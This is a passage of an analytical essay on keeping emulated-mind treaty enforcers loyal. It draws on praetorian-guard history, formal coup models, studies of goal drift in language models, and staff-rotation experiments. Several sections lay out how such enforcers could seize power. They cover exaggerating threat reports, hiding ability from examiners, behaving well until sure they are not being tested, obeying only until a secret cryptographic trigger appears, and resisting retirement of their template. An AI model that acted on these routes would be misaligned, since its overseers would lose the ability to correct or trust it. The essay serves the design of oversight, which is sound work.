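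Guards also found their best opportunities when the succession was unclear. Rome had no settled rule for choosing an emperor, and the praetorians intervened after a murder or during a civil war. In Egypt the heir was far away when his father died. Usually more than one Ottoman prince had a hereditary claim, so the Janissaries could remove a sultan and keep the dynasty. A treaty between governments does not depend on one person's life, but after a coup or disputed election in a member state, the enforcers would have to decide whose orders to accept. The outside court that judges whether orders are lawful could settle this too, if the treaty suspended that state's orders until the court ruled.

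In several of these episodes the corps also faced replacement or loss of rank. Turanshah was promoting rivals, Osman and Selim wanted new armies, and Galerius had ordered the praetorians to disband. Even in 41 the guardsmen had reason to fear for their jobs. These threats united men who disagreed on much else and gave them a reason to act before the new force was ready.

### What copies would and would not want

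Ordinary praetorians mostly wanted money and secure privileges. Kerr calls the guard "essentially a reactive force", which took what frightened emperors offered and demanded what treacherous prefects promised. A copy that will run for a day has no use for five years' wages, because it has no old age to provide for and no son to enrol. Principals could also keep demands from growing, because a reset copy would not remember what its predecessor had extorted. These advantages over human guards remove the motive behind most of the Roman cases.

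Copies might still want more hardware, longer terms or an end to resets. Deletion would be a stronger grievance than any the Janissaries had. Examiners could choose a template that accepts deletion, but a template that consents to being reset may not consent to being retired. Shulman's willing soldier dies knowing that other copies will carry on her projects, and a reset leaves such copies in place. If the principals switched to another template, no copies of her would remain in the force to continue her work, and a clan that had accepted every earlier deletion might resist this one. Its members could be selfless as individuals and still fight for the clan's survival, as Janissaries risked their lives for the corps. Vetting should therefore include orders to retire the template, given in circumstances the copies believe are real.

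The comparison with human guards understates the danger in other ways. A few thousand praetorians could kill an emperor but could not govern an empire, so they needed a new emperor to pay them and a civil administration to obey him. A clan as numerous as Shulman imagines could run the bureaucracy itself, so it could do without its principals, as the Mamluks did, and would not need to install a new ruler as the praetorians did with Claudius.

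Rome also had armies outside the guard that could reverse a capture. The frontier legions overthrew the man who had bought the throne within nine weeks of his taking power, and Constantine eventually abolished the guard. A singleton with a monopoly of force would have no outside army to do this. Its capture might therefore be permanent, even if its enforcers were less likely than praetorians to rebel in any given year.

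Principals who kept control of the hardware could remove an emulated guard much more safely than a human one. The guardsmen Vitellius dismissed went over to his enemy because they were still trained soldiers with a grudge. An archived clan could not do that unless somebody restarted it.

### Guards that stayed loyal

Famous guards are a biased sample, because historians write much more about the murder of an emperor by his soldiers than about the far longer periods when they protected him. Kerr argues that even the praetorians deserve a better reputation for the century before Vespasian became emperor in 69, calling it "a hundred years of fidelity", apart from a few isolated incidents. In AD 14, at most 1,500 of them helped end a mutiny by a force more than ten times as large. They also helped crush conspiracies against Claudius in 48 and Nero in 65.

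Kerr attributes this loyalty to both self-interest and belief. Officers ultimately depended on the emperor for promotion, and everyone remembered the civil wars before Augustus. Officers came under strain when the emperor and the aristocracy turned on each other, because many owed their careers to patrons on both sides. From Claudius's reign onwards, officers moved regularly between the city's forces, spending perhaps a year in each post, which limited the ties they could form with their men. A tribune and a centurion of the guard still joined the plot of 65, but most of the guard stayed loyal and the plot failed.

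Swiss guards have an even better reputation. Most of the pope's guard died in 1527 while he escaped from an army sacking Rome, and hundreds of Swiss soldiers died in 1792 defending the French king's palace against a revolutionary crowd. They were foreigners, like the Mamluks, so foreign birth cannot explain the difference. Part of the explanation is probably that Swiss soldiers had homes to return to and local governments that hired out regiments under contract, and a regiment that betrayed its employer would have made the others harder to hire out. The Mamluks of 1250 had no such government behind them, and their only prospects were in Egypt. In Shulman's joint teams, each lineage would have a government with a similar interest in the lineage's reputation, although that government might also be the one trying to cheat.

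These examples still do not show how often guards betray their rulers. Estimating that would require counting every guard, including its years without a betrayal, and statistical studies of modern armies come closer to doing so. The reasons for loyalty also do not carry over easily to copies. An emperor could promote a faithful officer, pay his men and give them land when they retired. The principals of a clan could offer very little to an enforcer who would not exist next week, except the assurance that the work it cared about would continue.

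## When taking over would pay

Between 1919 and 2004, 260 coups made up nearly 9 per cent of all changes of national leader, according to figures cited in McMahon and Slantchev's *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). In dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, coups caused more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader. These figures measure how rulers fell, not how often armies rebelled when they could have. To explain why some armies rebel and others do not, political scientists have built formal models of when a commander would gain by seizing power.

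The guardianship dilemma is that a force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Many scholars infer that danger from outside makes coups more likely, because it forces rulers to arm their soldiers. McMahon and Slantchev reply that whoever seizes power inherits the danger. After soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, the state still had to fight a rebellion by Tuareg forces. A commander who expects to lose such a fight has little reason to want the ruler's job. Their model describes human generals, so applying it to an emulated guard requires further argument.

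### A general's choice

The model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler picks the general and gives him military resources m, and he then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Finally, the general, or the ruler if she has defeated him, faces a threat of size T from outside the government, such as an invasion or a rebellion. For a treaty enforcement body, T would measure the threat from violators who might be strong enough to defeat it.

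The general's competence is θ. Against an opponent with resources x, he wins with probability

p(m, x) = θm / (θm + x).

Doubling a general's competence helps him as much as doubling his resources. The ruler's guards have strength 1, so a coup succeeds with probability p(m, 1).

Payoffs run from 0, for a general who is dead or in prison, to 1, for one who rules. A loyal general receives a benefit b, somewhere between 0 and 1, provided that he defeats the outside threat. A coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds. His expected payoffs are:

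- if he stays loyal, p(m, T) · b
- if he attempts a coup, p(m, 1) · p(m, T) − c

The coup payoff multiplies two probabilities because a usurper has to defeat the ruler and then the outside threat. A coup pays when

p(m, T) · [p(m, 1) − b] > c.

McMahon and Slantchev write the same condition as a threshold. Substituting θm / (θm + T) for p(m, T) and solving for T shows that the general stays loyal if and only if T is at least

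T* = (θm / c) · [θm / (θm + 1) − (b + c)].

The outside threat deters a coup only because the general loses c by attempting one. He must survive the threat to enjoy either b or the ruler's position, so a larger T reduces the value of both in the same proportion, but it does not reduce c, which he loses beforehand. If c were zero, he would rebel whenever p(m, 1) was greater than b, however large T was.

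### A guard that has disarmed everyone

Suppose that a guard has competence 1 and resources of 4, values loyal service at 0.5 and would give up 0.1 to attempt a coup. It would defeat the principals' own force of 1 with probability 4/5 = 0.8, and an outside threat of 12 with probability 4/16 = 0.25. The left side of the condition is then 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.075, which is less than the 0.1 it would give up, so the guard stays loyal. The threshold T* is 8 with these figures, so the guard would also stay loyal under any other threat of 8 or more.

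If the guard has disarmed every possible enemy, T is 0 and the guard is certain to survive. The left side rises to 0.3 and the guard takes over, even though its values and strength haven't changed.

| Outside threat | Principals' own force | Guard's chance against the threat | Guard's chance in a coup | Left side (compare with c = 0.1) | Guard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.075 | Stays loyal |
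| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Takes over |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Stays loyal |

McMahon and Slantchev mostly set aside threats smaller than 1, because a ruler in so little danger might not hire a general at all. But treaty parties would still need enforcers after everyone had disarmed, to stop the parties from rearming. The threshold still applies to these smaller threats, and a threat of 1 would not protect the principals either, since the left side would be 0.24.

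A ruler who knows the size of the threat can prevent a coup by limiting m, and in the model she always does, even if this leaves her army too weak to meet the threat. With the other figures unchanged, principals could safely give the guard resources of about 5.1 when T is 12, but only 1.5 when T is 0. A guard with resources of 4 would have to give up more than half of them as it finished disarming the world, which is also when it would gain most by refusing. The model ends after a single threat, but McMahon and Slantchev warn that the sudden end of a threat could put a ruler in grave danger from the army she built to meet it. They suggest that some rulers might prefer to keep a rivalry going.

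The prospect of rearmament might help deter a takeover, as an outside threat would. Governments that had accepted inspection by a lawful body might fight one that had seized power. In a version of the model where the guard has no enemy unless it takes over, the guard in this example stays loyal if that enemy would be at least a third as strong as the guard. But the principals would then depend on being able to rearm quickly, which the enforcement body exists to prevent.

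The principals could instead rely on a force of their own. McMahon and Slantchev set the ruler's force at 1 for convenience and note that any other fixed value would leave their results unchanged. If the principals keep a force of 4, equal to the guard's, a coup has an even chance of success. The guard then gains nothing by risking its benefit of 0.5 on a coup, and stays loyal whatever the outside threat. With no outside threat, a force of about 2.7 would be enough. But the size they need depends heavily on how content the guard is. If b were 0.2 instead of 0.5, they would need a force of more than 9. Two rival governments would also have to find a way to hold such a reserve without threatening each other.

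### When the guard also reports the threat

A ruler who knew as much about the threat as her general could always prevent a coup by choosing the right m. McMahon and Slantchev explain coups by supposing that the general knows more. In their model he knows whether the threat is small or large, while the ruler knows only how likely each is. If she thinks the small threat likely enough, she gives him only as much as will keep him loyal when the threat is small. He is then loyal in either case, but his army is too weak if the threat is large. If she thinks the large threat likely enough, she gives him more, and he rebels if the threat is small.

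Coups in this model therefore come from overestimating a threat. Suppose the principals in the worked example believe that T is 12 and give their guard resources of 4, but the guard knows that T is only 2. The left side is then 0.2, so the guard takes over, although a force of that size would have been safe if T were 12.

In the model, the ruler forms her estimate without any report from the general, but an enforcement body would be its principals' main source of information about violations, so it could create the overestimate itself. It might exaggerate the weapons it had found, or shut down the last hidden laboratory without reporting it. Principals who suspected this would discount true warnings too, and might give their enforcers too few resources to deal with a real violator.

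Confidential inspection makes the enforcers' reports hard to check, because the short messages and resets that protect each state's secrets also keep the evidence from everyone else. Each government knows whether it is cheating but not whether the others are, so only the enforcers would have an estimate of the total threat. Joint teams offer some protection, because copies from every party's lineage would have to support a false report.

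The gap between the two estimates may also grow with time. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that rulers and generals are both certain of the danger during a war, but can come to disagree about it in a long peace, when every threat is hypothetical. They would expect coups to be most likely after long periods of peace, and they cite studies that found fewer coups in countries at war or in a crisis. Those findings have other possible explanations, such as that soldiers at war have fewer opportunities to rebel. A world that had disarmed under inspection would have no wars to correct a false estimate for as long as the treaty worked.

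Principals might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a less able template. Economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that rulers prefer less competent agents, because a competent agent is better at noticing when the enemy is weak and so is more tempted to betray the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev disagree. In their model, a ruler has to pay for resources but gets competence free, so she does best to hire the ablest general and give him fewer resources. They checked this against the careers of 27 senior Iraqi commanders who served in the last two years of the war with Iran. Saddam Hussein kept or promoted 19 of them after the war, although he no longer needed them to fight Iran.

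They call this evidence only suggestive, and it comes from one regime. They also assume a ruler can observe competence directly, but a very able emulation might hide some of its ability from its examiners.

### Broken promises and guards who stand aside

Principals might promise their enforcers rewards for staying loyal. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study governments that need an effective army but also have to control it. In their model, as McMahon and Slantchev describe it, a ruler who cannot credibly promise a high enough wage to a full-sized army will keep a smaller one and accept weaker defences. Treaty parties could likewise cap the size of the enforcement body, but a cap low enough to keep it loyal might leave it unable to defeat a determined violator. Limiting the number of enforcers would also achieve little by itself, since software can multiply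 as fast as hardware becomes available to run it.

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) explains why soldiers might not believe a promise of future pay. In their model, a rich elite builds an army to prevent democracy. If democracy comes anyway, the new government will cut the army back at the first opportunity. The soldiers foresee this, so such promises are worthless to them. The government may be unable to pay them enough in the meantime to match what they could expect from military rule.

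A foreign threat helps, because a government that still needs its army has a reason to go on paying it. Let λ be the probability that the threat disappears in any given period, after which the government disbands the army. The government can prevent a coup if and only if the coup's chance of success is no greater than

[(1 − β)(1 − β(1 − λ)) / (βλ)] · [w / (w − a)].

β is the weight soldiers give to the next period relative to the present one, w is a soldier's pay under military rule, and a is what an ordinary worker receives in a democracy. If β is 0.9 and w is twice a, the limit is about 0.22 when the threat is sure to disappear after one period, and about 0.42 when it has a one in ten chance of disappearing each period. A government in a lasting rivalry can therefore keep a more dangerous army loyal.

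Both models link the loss of a foreign enemy to coups, but for different reasons, and the difference matters in a disarmed world. The danger comes from a general who no longer fears an enemy in McMahon and Slantchev's model, and from soldiers whose government no longer needs them in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Treaty parties would need inspectors for as long as anyone could rebuild a weapon, so a promise to maintain an enforcement body could stay credible long after the last arsenal was gone. A promise to keep a particular clan would be less credible, because the parties could switch to another template and lose little.

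Acemoglu and colleagues also find that oil and other natural resources make coups against new democracies more likely, because soldiers have more to seize. Enforcers who captured the enforcement body might gain much of the world's computing hardware, and this prize would grow with the economy. A loyal clan's b, on the scale from 0 to 1, would fall as the prize grew, even if the principals treated the clan no worse.

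Guards can also betray a ruler without attempting a coup, by declining to defend the government against a rebellion or uprising (Paine 2022, *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*). Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason, since such armies often survive regime change intact. On his account, a competent army will be loyal only if the rebels are radical enough to threaten the entire existing elite.

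The reassuring part of McMahon and Slantchev's result is weaker if the outsider might keep the guard on, because their model assumes that the general gets nothing if the outsider wins. In the worked example with a threat of 12, the loyal guard has a one in four chance of keeping a benefit of 0.5, which is worth 0.125. A violator could persuade the guard to stand aside by credibly offering to keep it on in conditions it valued at 0.2. The principals would then lose even though the large threat had prevented a coup.

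An enforcement body could betray its principals by deliberately overlooking a hidden weapon, and they might be unable to tell this from an honest mistake. The betrayal alone would not be capture, because it would serve the violator's will rather than the enforcers'. But enforcers who could credibly threaten it might gain a veto over their principals. A clan devoted to the treaty would probably find a violator's bribe repugnant, but one that cared mostly about having its copies run might accept it.

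### What a copy could want from power

An enforcer that wants no wage still fits these models if it prefers some outcomes to others, including outcomes after its own deletion. Any values of b and c for such an enforcer are guesses.

Suppose a clan cares only about keeping a certain weapon out of the world. A payoff of 1 is then the success it would expect if it were in charge, and b is the success it expects under its principals. A clan that trusted the principals would have a b close to 1. Its b would fall each time a government obstructed an inspection or cut the budget, even if the clan had never wanted anything for itself. High confidence in its own judgement would also lower b, and could lead the clan to seize power to save the treaty.

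Armies usually have more selfish reasons for a coup. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the political scientist Eric Nordlinger's view that the great majority of coups are at least partly about the military's corporate interests. A clan might likewise fight to keep its template in use. Enforcers could also act because they feared that the principals meant to alter their minds, or because they sympathized with other emulations. An emulated officer who policed experiments on emulations might decide that governments were treating her own kind cruelly. Examiners who tested only for greed and ambition would miss this motive.

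Copies that are willing to be deleted probably have less to lose from a failed coup. A human officer who fails may lose decades of life, whereas a copy due for deletion that evening loses a few hours. The clan could still lose its place in the force, so c would probably not fall to zero. If c falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the worked example, the outside threat needed to keep the guard loyal rises from 8 to 116. Willingness to be deleted makes regular resets acceptable, but it could also remove much of the deterrent that works on generals.

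A moral objection to seizing power would raise c, because the sense of betrayal would weigh on a copy whether its coup succeeded or failed. McMahon and Slantchev assume that b + c is less than 1 for every general, because anyone else would stay loyal even if a coup were certain to succeed. Vetting a template amounts to searching for a person whose b + c is at least 1. With b at 0.5, a copy whose c was 0.5 or more would stay loyal however strong it was, even with no outside threat and no reserve force to oppose it. McMahon and Slantchev treat loyalty as a decision that follows from a general's circumstances, while Shulman relies on it being a disposition that examiners can find in a person and copy. The two views are compatible, because a loyal disposition can be represented as a high b or a high c.

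Some people may refuse to consider a coup, whatever they or their cause would gain. If examiners could reliably identify such a person, the calculation would be irrelevant. For anyone else, vetting only changes the numbers in that calculation. A candidate may object to coups because she believes they do great harm, but her objection could weaken if she later thought her principals were about to do something worse. Her b therefore depends partly on how the principals behave after the examination, which examiners cannot test in advance.

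McMahon and Slantchev's model has a single general and leaves out the work of organising a plot. A ruler with a thousand human officers can expect some to stay loyal when others would rebel. A thousand fresh copies of one template, given the same news about their principals, would probably all become willing to rebel at the same time.

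## Drift away from the template, and rotation as a remedy

Two copies of one inspector are identical only at the moment they start. Suppose one spends her first month at a laboratory whose staff lie to her, while the other works with officials who are open and helpful. Their different memories matter little, but they may also come to disagree about whether the treaty parties deserve their loyalty. If they do, at least one has drifted from the template.

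The evidence on drift and rotation consists of arguments, experiments with students and language models, and records of auditors who changed clients. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They ask whether an institution staffed by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) could pursue the same values for millions of years.

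They mostly consider newly designed minds and see two drawbacks to using emulations. People's values drift in many unnecessary ways, and people partly want things for themselves. If each copy wants its own happiness, copies of one person can conflict.

### How identical copies come apart

Finnveden and colleagues list several ordinary causes of change in human values: hunger and other changes in the body, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. They think people probably change in these ways because it was useful to our ancestors, so the designers of a new kind of mind might be able to leave such tendencies out. An emulation would have them all, because it copies a brain that already has them.

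Some of these causes would matter less for an emulated enforcer, which need never go hungry and would not have time to grow old during a short term of service. But whoever runs an emulation can adjust its simulated brain chemistry. Examiners might do this to see how a candidate behaves under stress, and an intruder might do it to make a serving inspector more trusting. Such tampering could change many copies at once, though it would leave a properly protected template untouched.

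Emulated inspectors would probably still feel social pressure. If they talk mainly to one another, they could come to share an opinion of the governments they serve, and a newcomer would find it awkward to disagree.

New information is the hardest cause of drift to remove, because enforcers cannot work without it. Digital error correction can preserve a template perfectly, but it can't prevent changes that come from a mind working as it should. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, rather than stored in a separate file that operators could lock. An inspector who gets better at detecting lies may also become more suspicious. Hanson raised a similar objection to Shulman's scheme in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He doubted that anyone could easily separate a large mind's values from the rest of it, and warned that finding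 and removing differences in values might be expensive.

Selection can change a whole force even if its members stop changing. Shulman suggests training thousands or millions of copies in different ways and building the next generation's template from those that perform best. Suppose one inspector in a thousand has become unusually zealous and reports twice as many violations as the others. If operators copied inspectors in proportion to the violations they reported, the ratio of zealots to others would double every generation. The operators would see only a steady improvement in results while the ratio rose from 1:999 to 1,024:999 in ten generations, making just over half the force zealots.

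Language models provide some evidence that running software can drift, although they don't emulate anyone's brain. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal and then exposed them to competing goals over records of more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). All the models drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when the researchers applied pressure against the goal. They drifted partly because they increasingly imitated patterns in the record as it grew longer.

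*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found that newer models drifted much less. Each model managed a simulated investment fund for 30 steps with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to favour companies with low emissions. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably. So engineers can reduce the tendency to drift under pressure in systems they train. They would have less freedom to alter an emulation, because it is useful as an enforcer only if it remains the person the parties chose.

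### Resetting a million enforcers

Suppose each copy has a risk r of 0.0001 of drifting on every day it experiences, and a million copies are serving. The risk is an invented figure, and real drift might not happen at a steady rate. If operators reset every copy after a term of T = 10 subjective days, and stagger the resets, the copies on duty have been running for five days on average. The share that has drifted is then about

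rT / 2 = 0.0001 × 10 / 2 = 0.0005,

which is 500 copies. Halving the term would halve the number.

Without resets, the share of copies that has drifted after t subjective days is 1 − (1 − r)^t. At human speed, about 36,000 of the million copies would drift within a year. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year contains 365,000 subjective days. Half the copies would drift within the first calendar week, and almost certainly none would still be loyal by the end of the year.

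Resets shorten each case of drift but do not make drift rarer. A million copies running at 1,000 times human speed would still produce about 100,000 new cases every calendar day, though each would last only five subjective days on average before a reset ended it. Resets therefore protect well against a plot that takes a month to organise, but poorly against a copy that needs one minute to send a weapon design to the wrong person.

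Voting can help with quick decisions. Finnveden and colleagues propose having many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, then adopting the majority view. If three copies voted on each decision in the example, and each drifted independently of the others, the chance that at least two had drifted would be about 3 × 0.0005², or less than one in a million.

This result holds only if inspectors drift independently of one another. News that one treaty party had massacred prisoners would reach every inspector on the same day and might move most of them in the same direction, and a vote would then confirm the change. The estimate of 500 would be wrong for the same reason, because almost nobody would have drifted on most days, while nearly everybody might have on a few.

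### Supervisors who know less

Constant resets would leave nobody with enough experience for difficult work. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest giving as much control as possible to copies that have changed little, and letting experienced copies act only under their supervision. Applied to an enforcement body, their proposals would work roughly as follows:

1. Examiners find the smallest amount of training that gives a trusted copy the skill it needs, and test the trained copy in situations it is likely to meet.
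2. Operators often reset copies whose work needs little background. Short terms also make testing easier, since examiners only have to predict a copy's behaviour over a few days.
3. When a case requires long experience, less experienced copies check what the experienced one proposes to do. They may not be able to judge every step, but they can block anything catastrophic.
4. Examiners keep testing the experienced copies as they learn, and use more expensive tests on any that look suspicious.
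5. For a decision with very high stakes, operators start several fresh copies and describe the situation to each in a different way. The copies then compare their conclusions, and may also advise on how to brief further copies.

Supervisors also need a way to distinguish drift from learning. An inspector who discovers that a suspected weapons plant makes vaccines should change her mind. Finnveden and colleagues would suspect drift if the experienced copy now wanted something that clearly contradicted its original values, or if a less-informed copy, after hearing a short but faithful summary of the other's reasoning, was confident that it had broken a rule the original inspector never wanted broken. Another warning sign is a conclusion that depends on the order in which a copy heard the arguments, if the copies themselves agree that the order should not matter.

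Supervisors could check whether an enforcer still shares the template's values, or only whether it still intends to follow rulings from a central source. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with a very complex goal would probably prefer the narrower check, because loyalty to a ruling is easier to define than agreement on a whole set of values. The narrower check also seems better suited to a treaty, since the parties don't need an inspector to share all their opinions as long as she does what the treaty's court decides. A central source can go wrong, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having more than one and settling any disagreements before issuing a ruling.

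A supervisor who knows less is useful because she has not read whatever changed the other copy's mind, but this becomes a disadvantage when the other copy is right. If an experienced inspector asks for permission to search a children's hospital, a fresh copy might conclude that her colleague has lost all sense of proportion. To judge the request fairly, she would have to study the evidence, which might then change her in the same way it changed the inspector.

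Finnveden and colleagues answer that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift can stop engaging with information that keeps causing such disputes and choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it is not the best. This is reasonable advice for an institution that can wait, but an enforcement body may have no safe option if a violator is days away from using a weapon. A clever violator could also create disputes on purpose to delay the inspectors and gain time.

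### Tests and the inputs nobody can fake

A disloyal enforcer that suspected a test could behave well until it was sure it was on duty. Finnveden and colleagues think testers can usually deal with this if they are at least as able as the copy they are testing, because they would notice and remove any flaw that could reveal the test. A tester started from the same template would be as able as the copy, though the most trustworthy tester might be one with no reason to sympathise with it.

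With unlimited copies of one person, examiners could hold thousands of conversations, each with a different partner. Some copies might be stressed or on drugs, and others might spend years in an unfamiliar environment. Examiners could also record activity in each simulated brain and look for signs of lying. Finnveden and colleagues think the conversations alone should give an excellent understanding of the person's goals.

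If examiners could read a copy's thoughts directly, they might see it trying to work out whether it was being tested, which would be a warning sign. They might even alter its beliefs so that it was certain the test scenario was real.

However, a copy might wait for an input that the testers cannot produce. Finnveden and colleagues give an example from cryptography. Multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but recovering the primes from their product is extremely hard. Suppose a government publishes such a product, keeps the two primes secret, and supplies a template who has privately agreed to obey the treaty until someone shows her those primes. She could check them in a moment with any computer. The other party's testers could test her for years and never find the input that would make her disloyal.

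A long and complicated history could serve the same purpose. Examiners could forge a day's news, but forging a consistent year of news from every country would take a lot of work. Resets help the examiners, since a copy with a ten-day term learns about the previous year only from a briefing, which is easy to forge.

For inputs that testers still can't cover, Finnveden and colleagues recommend supervising a copy whenever something recognisably unprecedented appears. They also hope that better tools for reading minds would reveal a hidden plan before anyone triggered it. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to accept the trade-offs could eventually develop AI that such tools could read well, because it could choose designs partly for their readability. An emulation's designers can't do this, because they have to reproduce a brain as they find it.

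Testing can also corrupt the testers, because an examiner who gives a copy a persuasive argument for rebellion has to read it too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if even a few unaffected testers raise the alarm, operators should reset both the candidate and everyone who examined it. They conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. Their reasoning is careful but untested, and they assume that the minds basically share the institution's goals at the start.

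### Three kinds of rotation

Resets are one form of rotation, the regular replacement of those who hold a post. The principals could also move a running copy to another post or replace the template from which they start all the copies, and each of these three measures deals with a different danger.

| Rotation | What changes | Danger it meets | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | A running copy's memories and any values it has acquired | Drift, tampering with a serving copy, and knowledge of state secrets | The template's character, and the memories of the people it dealt with |
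| Reassignment | The post in which a copy serves | Ties between an inspector and those she inspects | Any drift that has already happened |
| Change of template | The person whose copies do the work | A known flaw or outdated loyalty in the old template | Faulty rules and equipment, and perhaps new flaws |

Some customs administrations already move officials between offices at regular intervals, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. Moving emulated staff would cost almost nothing, but a copy that had come to despise its principals would still despise them in its next post.

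Combining a reset with reassignment would erase an inspector's memory of a corrupt relationship and keep the fresh copy away from the official involved. If operators only reset her, an official who had offered her a bribe would still know which arguments she had found tempting and could try them again on the fresh copy.

### When officials and auditors rotate

Experiments on rotating human staff mostly concern reassignment and bribery. In 1998 the German government told its ministries to rotate staff in posts vulnerable to corruption. Klaus Abbink tested the idea with students in Bonn in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and published the experiment in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

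Half the students played firms and half played public officials, although the instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, an experimental currency, to offer an official up to 9 talers. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount offered, but there was a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose all their earnings and leave the game.

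The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave the firm and the official 36 talers each, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the 16 other participants 3. A selfish official who never expected to meet the firm again would keep the bribe and decide honestly, so a selfish firm would offer nothing.

In an earlier experiment, 18 pairs had played the game together for all 30 rounds. Abbink ran three new sessions of 18 students in which the computer formed new pairs at random in every round. The average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and officials made the corrupt choice in 14.3 per cent of rounds, down from 43.3 per cent. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour than those in fixed pairs.

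Later experiments found a similar effect on officials but a less consistent one on bribers. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted and the number of harmful decisions, but just as many firms offered bribes. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often to strangers. German firms expected this and offered bribes less often.

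These are large effects, but they come from students playing for small sums, and Abbink's random matching is more thorough than any real office could manage. His explanation also applies only partly to copies. He expected rotation to work because officials could not hope for further bribes, firms would trust them less, and firms would find an unfamiliar official hard to predict. The first reason holds for a copy facing deletion, who has no future income to lose, unless the violator can reward her clan. But anyone who has dealt with one copy of a template is familiar with them all, so a violator who had bribed one inspector would have good reason to expect the next to accept the same offer.

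Evidence from auditors, who inspect company accounts, is closer to an inspectorate's everyday work. American law requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to hand over to a colleague after five years and stay away for another five. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) studied 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014. Their regulatory data covered more than 17,900 annual audits and 3,852 changes of partner, 62 per cent of them due to the five-year rule.

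Gipper and colleagues found little evidence that familiarity made auditors careless. On average, the quality of audits did not decline towards the end of a partner's five years, and it showed little sign of improving under a new partner. They measured quality in several ways, including companies' later corrections to their accounts and the faults that regulators found in audits. However, companies announced more corrections in the two years after a change of partner, possibly because new partners were finding old mistakes. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version of the study, reaches the same overall conclusion.

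Rotation may still have been useful. Every partner in the study knew that somebody else would soon take over, and Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline. The study could not show what would happen if partners stayed for twenty years. Some earlier studies of compulsory partner rotation found better audits, some found worse ones and some found no change.

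Replacing the whole audit firm, which is more like changing the template, caused more disruption than replacing one partner. The first year's audit took far more hours, and regulators were more likely to find faults in it. Gipper and colleagues think this is probably because the new firm doesn't know its client well. They also found that partners who left before their five years were up, for unexplained reasons, had often just led poor audits. Audit firms therefore seem to remove some partners for bad work, and an enforcement body could do the same in addition to rotating everyone on schedule.

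### The costs of starting afresh

New partners in the audit study worked longer hours in their first year because they had to learn about the client. A reset enforcer would have the same problem far more often. If a briefing takes one subjective day and a term lasts ten, the force loses a tenth of its working time. Cutting the term to two days would reduce the number of drifted copies in the example from 500 to 100, but briefings would take up half the working time.

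Principals could avoid this by saving what the best inspectors had learned, but copies that adapt to different tasks might have no easy way to merge their knowledge into one mind. Hanson argues that a force made entirely of brief copies of one central mind would be much less innovative. A template that is good on average might also be worse at each task than a specialist. Using several specialised templates would solve this, but it would require more vetting.

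A fresh copy also needs a briefing, so it depends on whoever briefs it. For large clients, auditors handle the briefing by having the next partner shadow the current one before the handover. This saves time but lets the outgoing partner pass on his assumptions.

Menon and colleagues tested something close to this with language models. GPT-4o-mini first ran the investment fund for 30 steps and drifted from its goal. Other models then received its full record and managed the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its drift, though they had shown practically none when they started from scratch. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they answer generally recognised the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

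In another version, the instructions told the model to reduce emissions first and then pursue profit. GPT-4o-mini again ran the fund first and handed it over ten steps after it should have switched. When the emissions phase had lasted 32 steps, GPT-5.1 was the only successor that consistently returned to the proper goal within ten steps. Others invested new money correctly but kept the shares their predecessor should have sold. An inspector might similarly apply the law fairly to new cases while leaving inherited, unjustified restrictions in place.

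Menon and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and preliminary results from a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect varies widely between settings. People may also be more sceptical of a predecessor's notes than language models are. Still, the result shows how a reset can fail when a fresh copy reads an old record. If a misleading briefing made one fresh copy in a thousand disloyal, about 1,000 of the million enforcers would be disloyal for their entire terms. Shorter terms would reduce only the 500 who drifted later. Briefing several copies differently and comparing their conclusions would help, as long as their information did not all come from one source.

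Rotation also faces a serious moral objection. A million posts with terms of ten subjective days, run at 1,000 times human speed, would require 36.5 billion deletions a year, more than four times the number of people now alive. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets, and some kinds of testing, would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. They do not pursue the question, partly because they also want to know what unscrupulous people could do. Treaty parties that staffed a police force with emulated people would find it harder to set aside.

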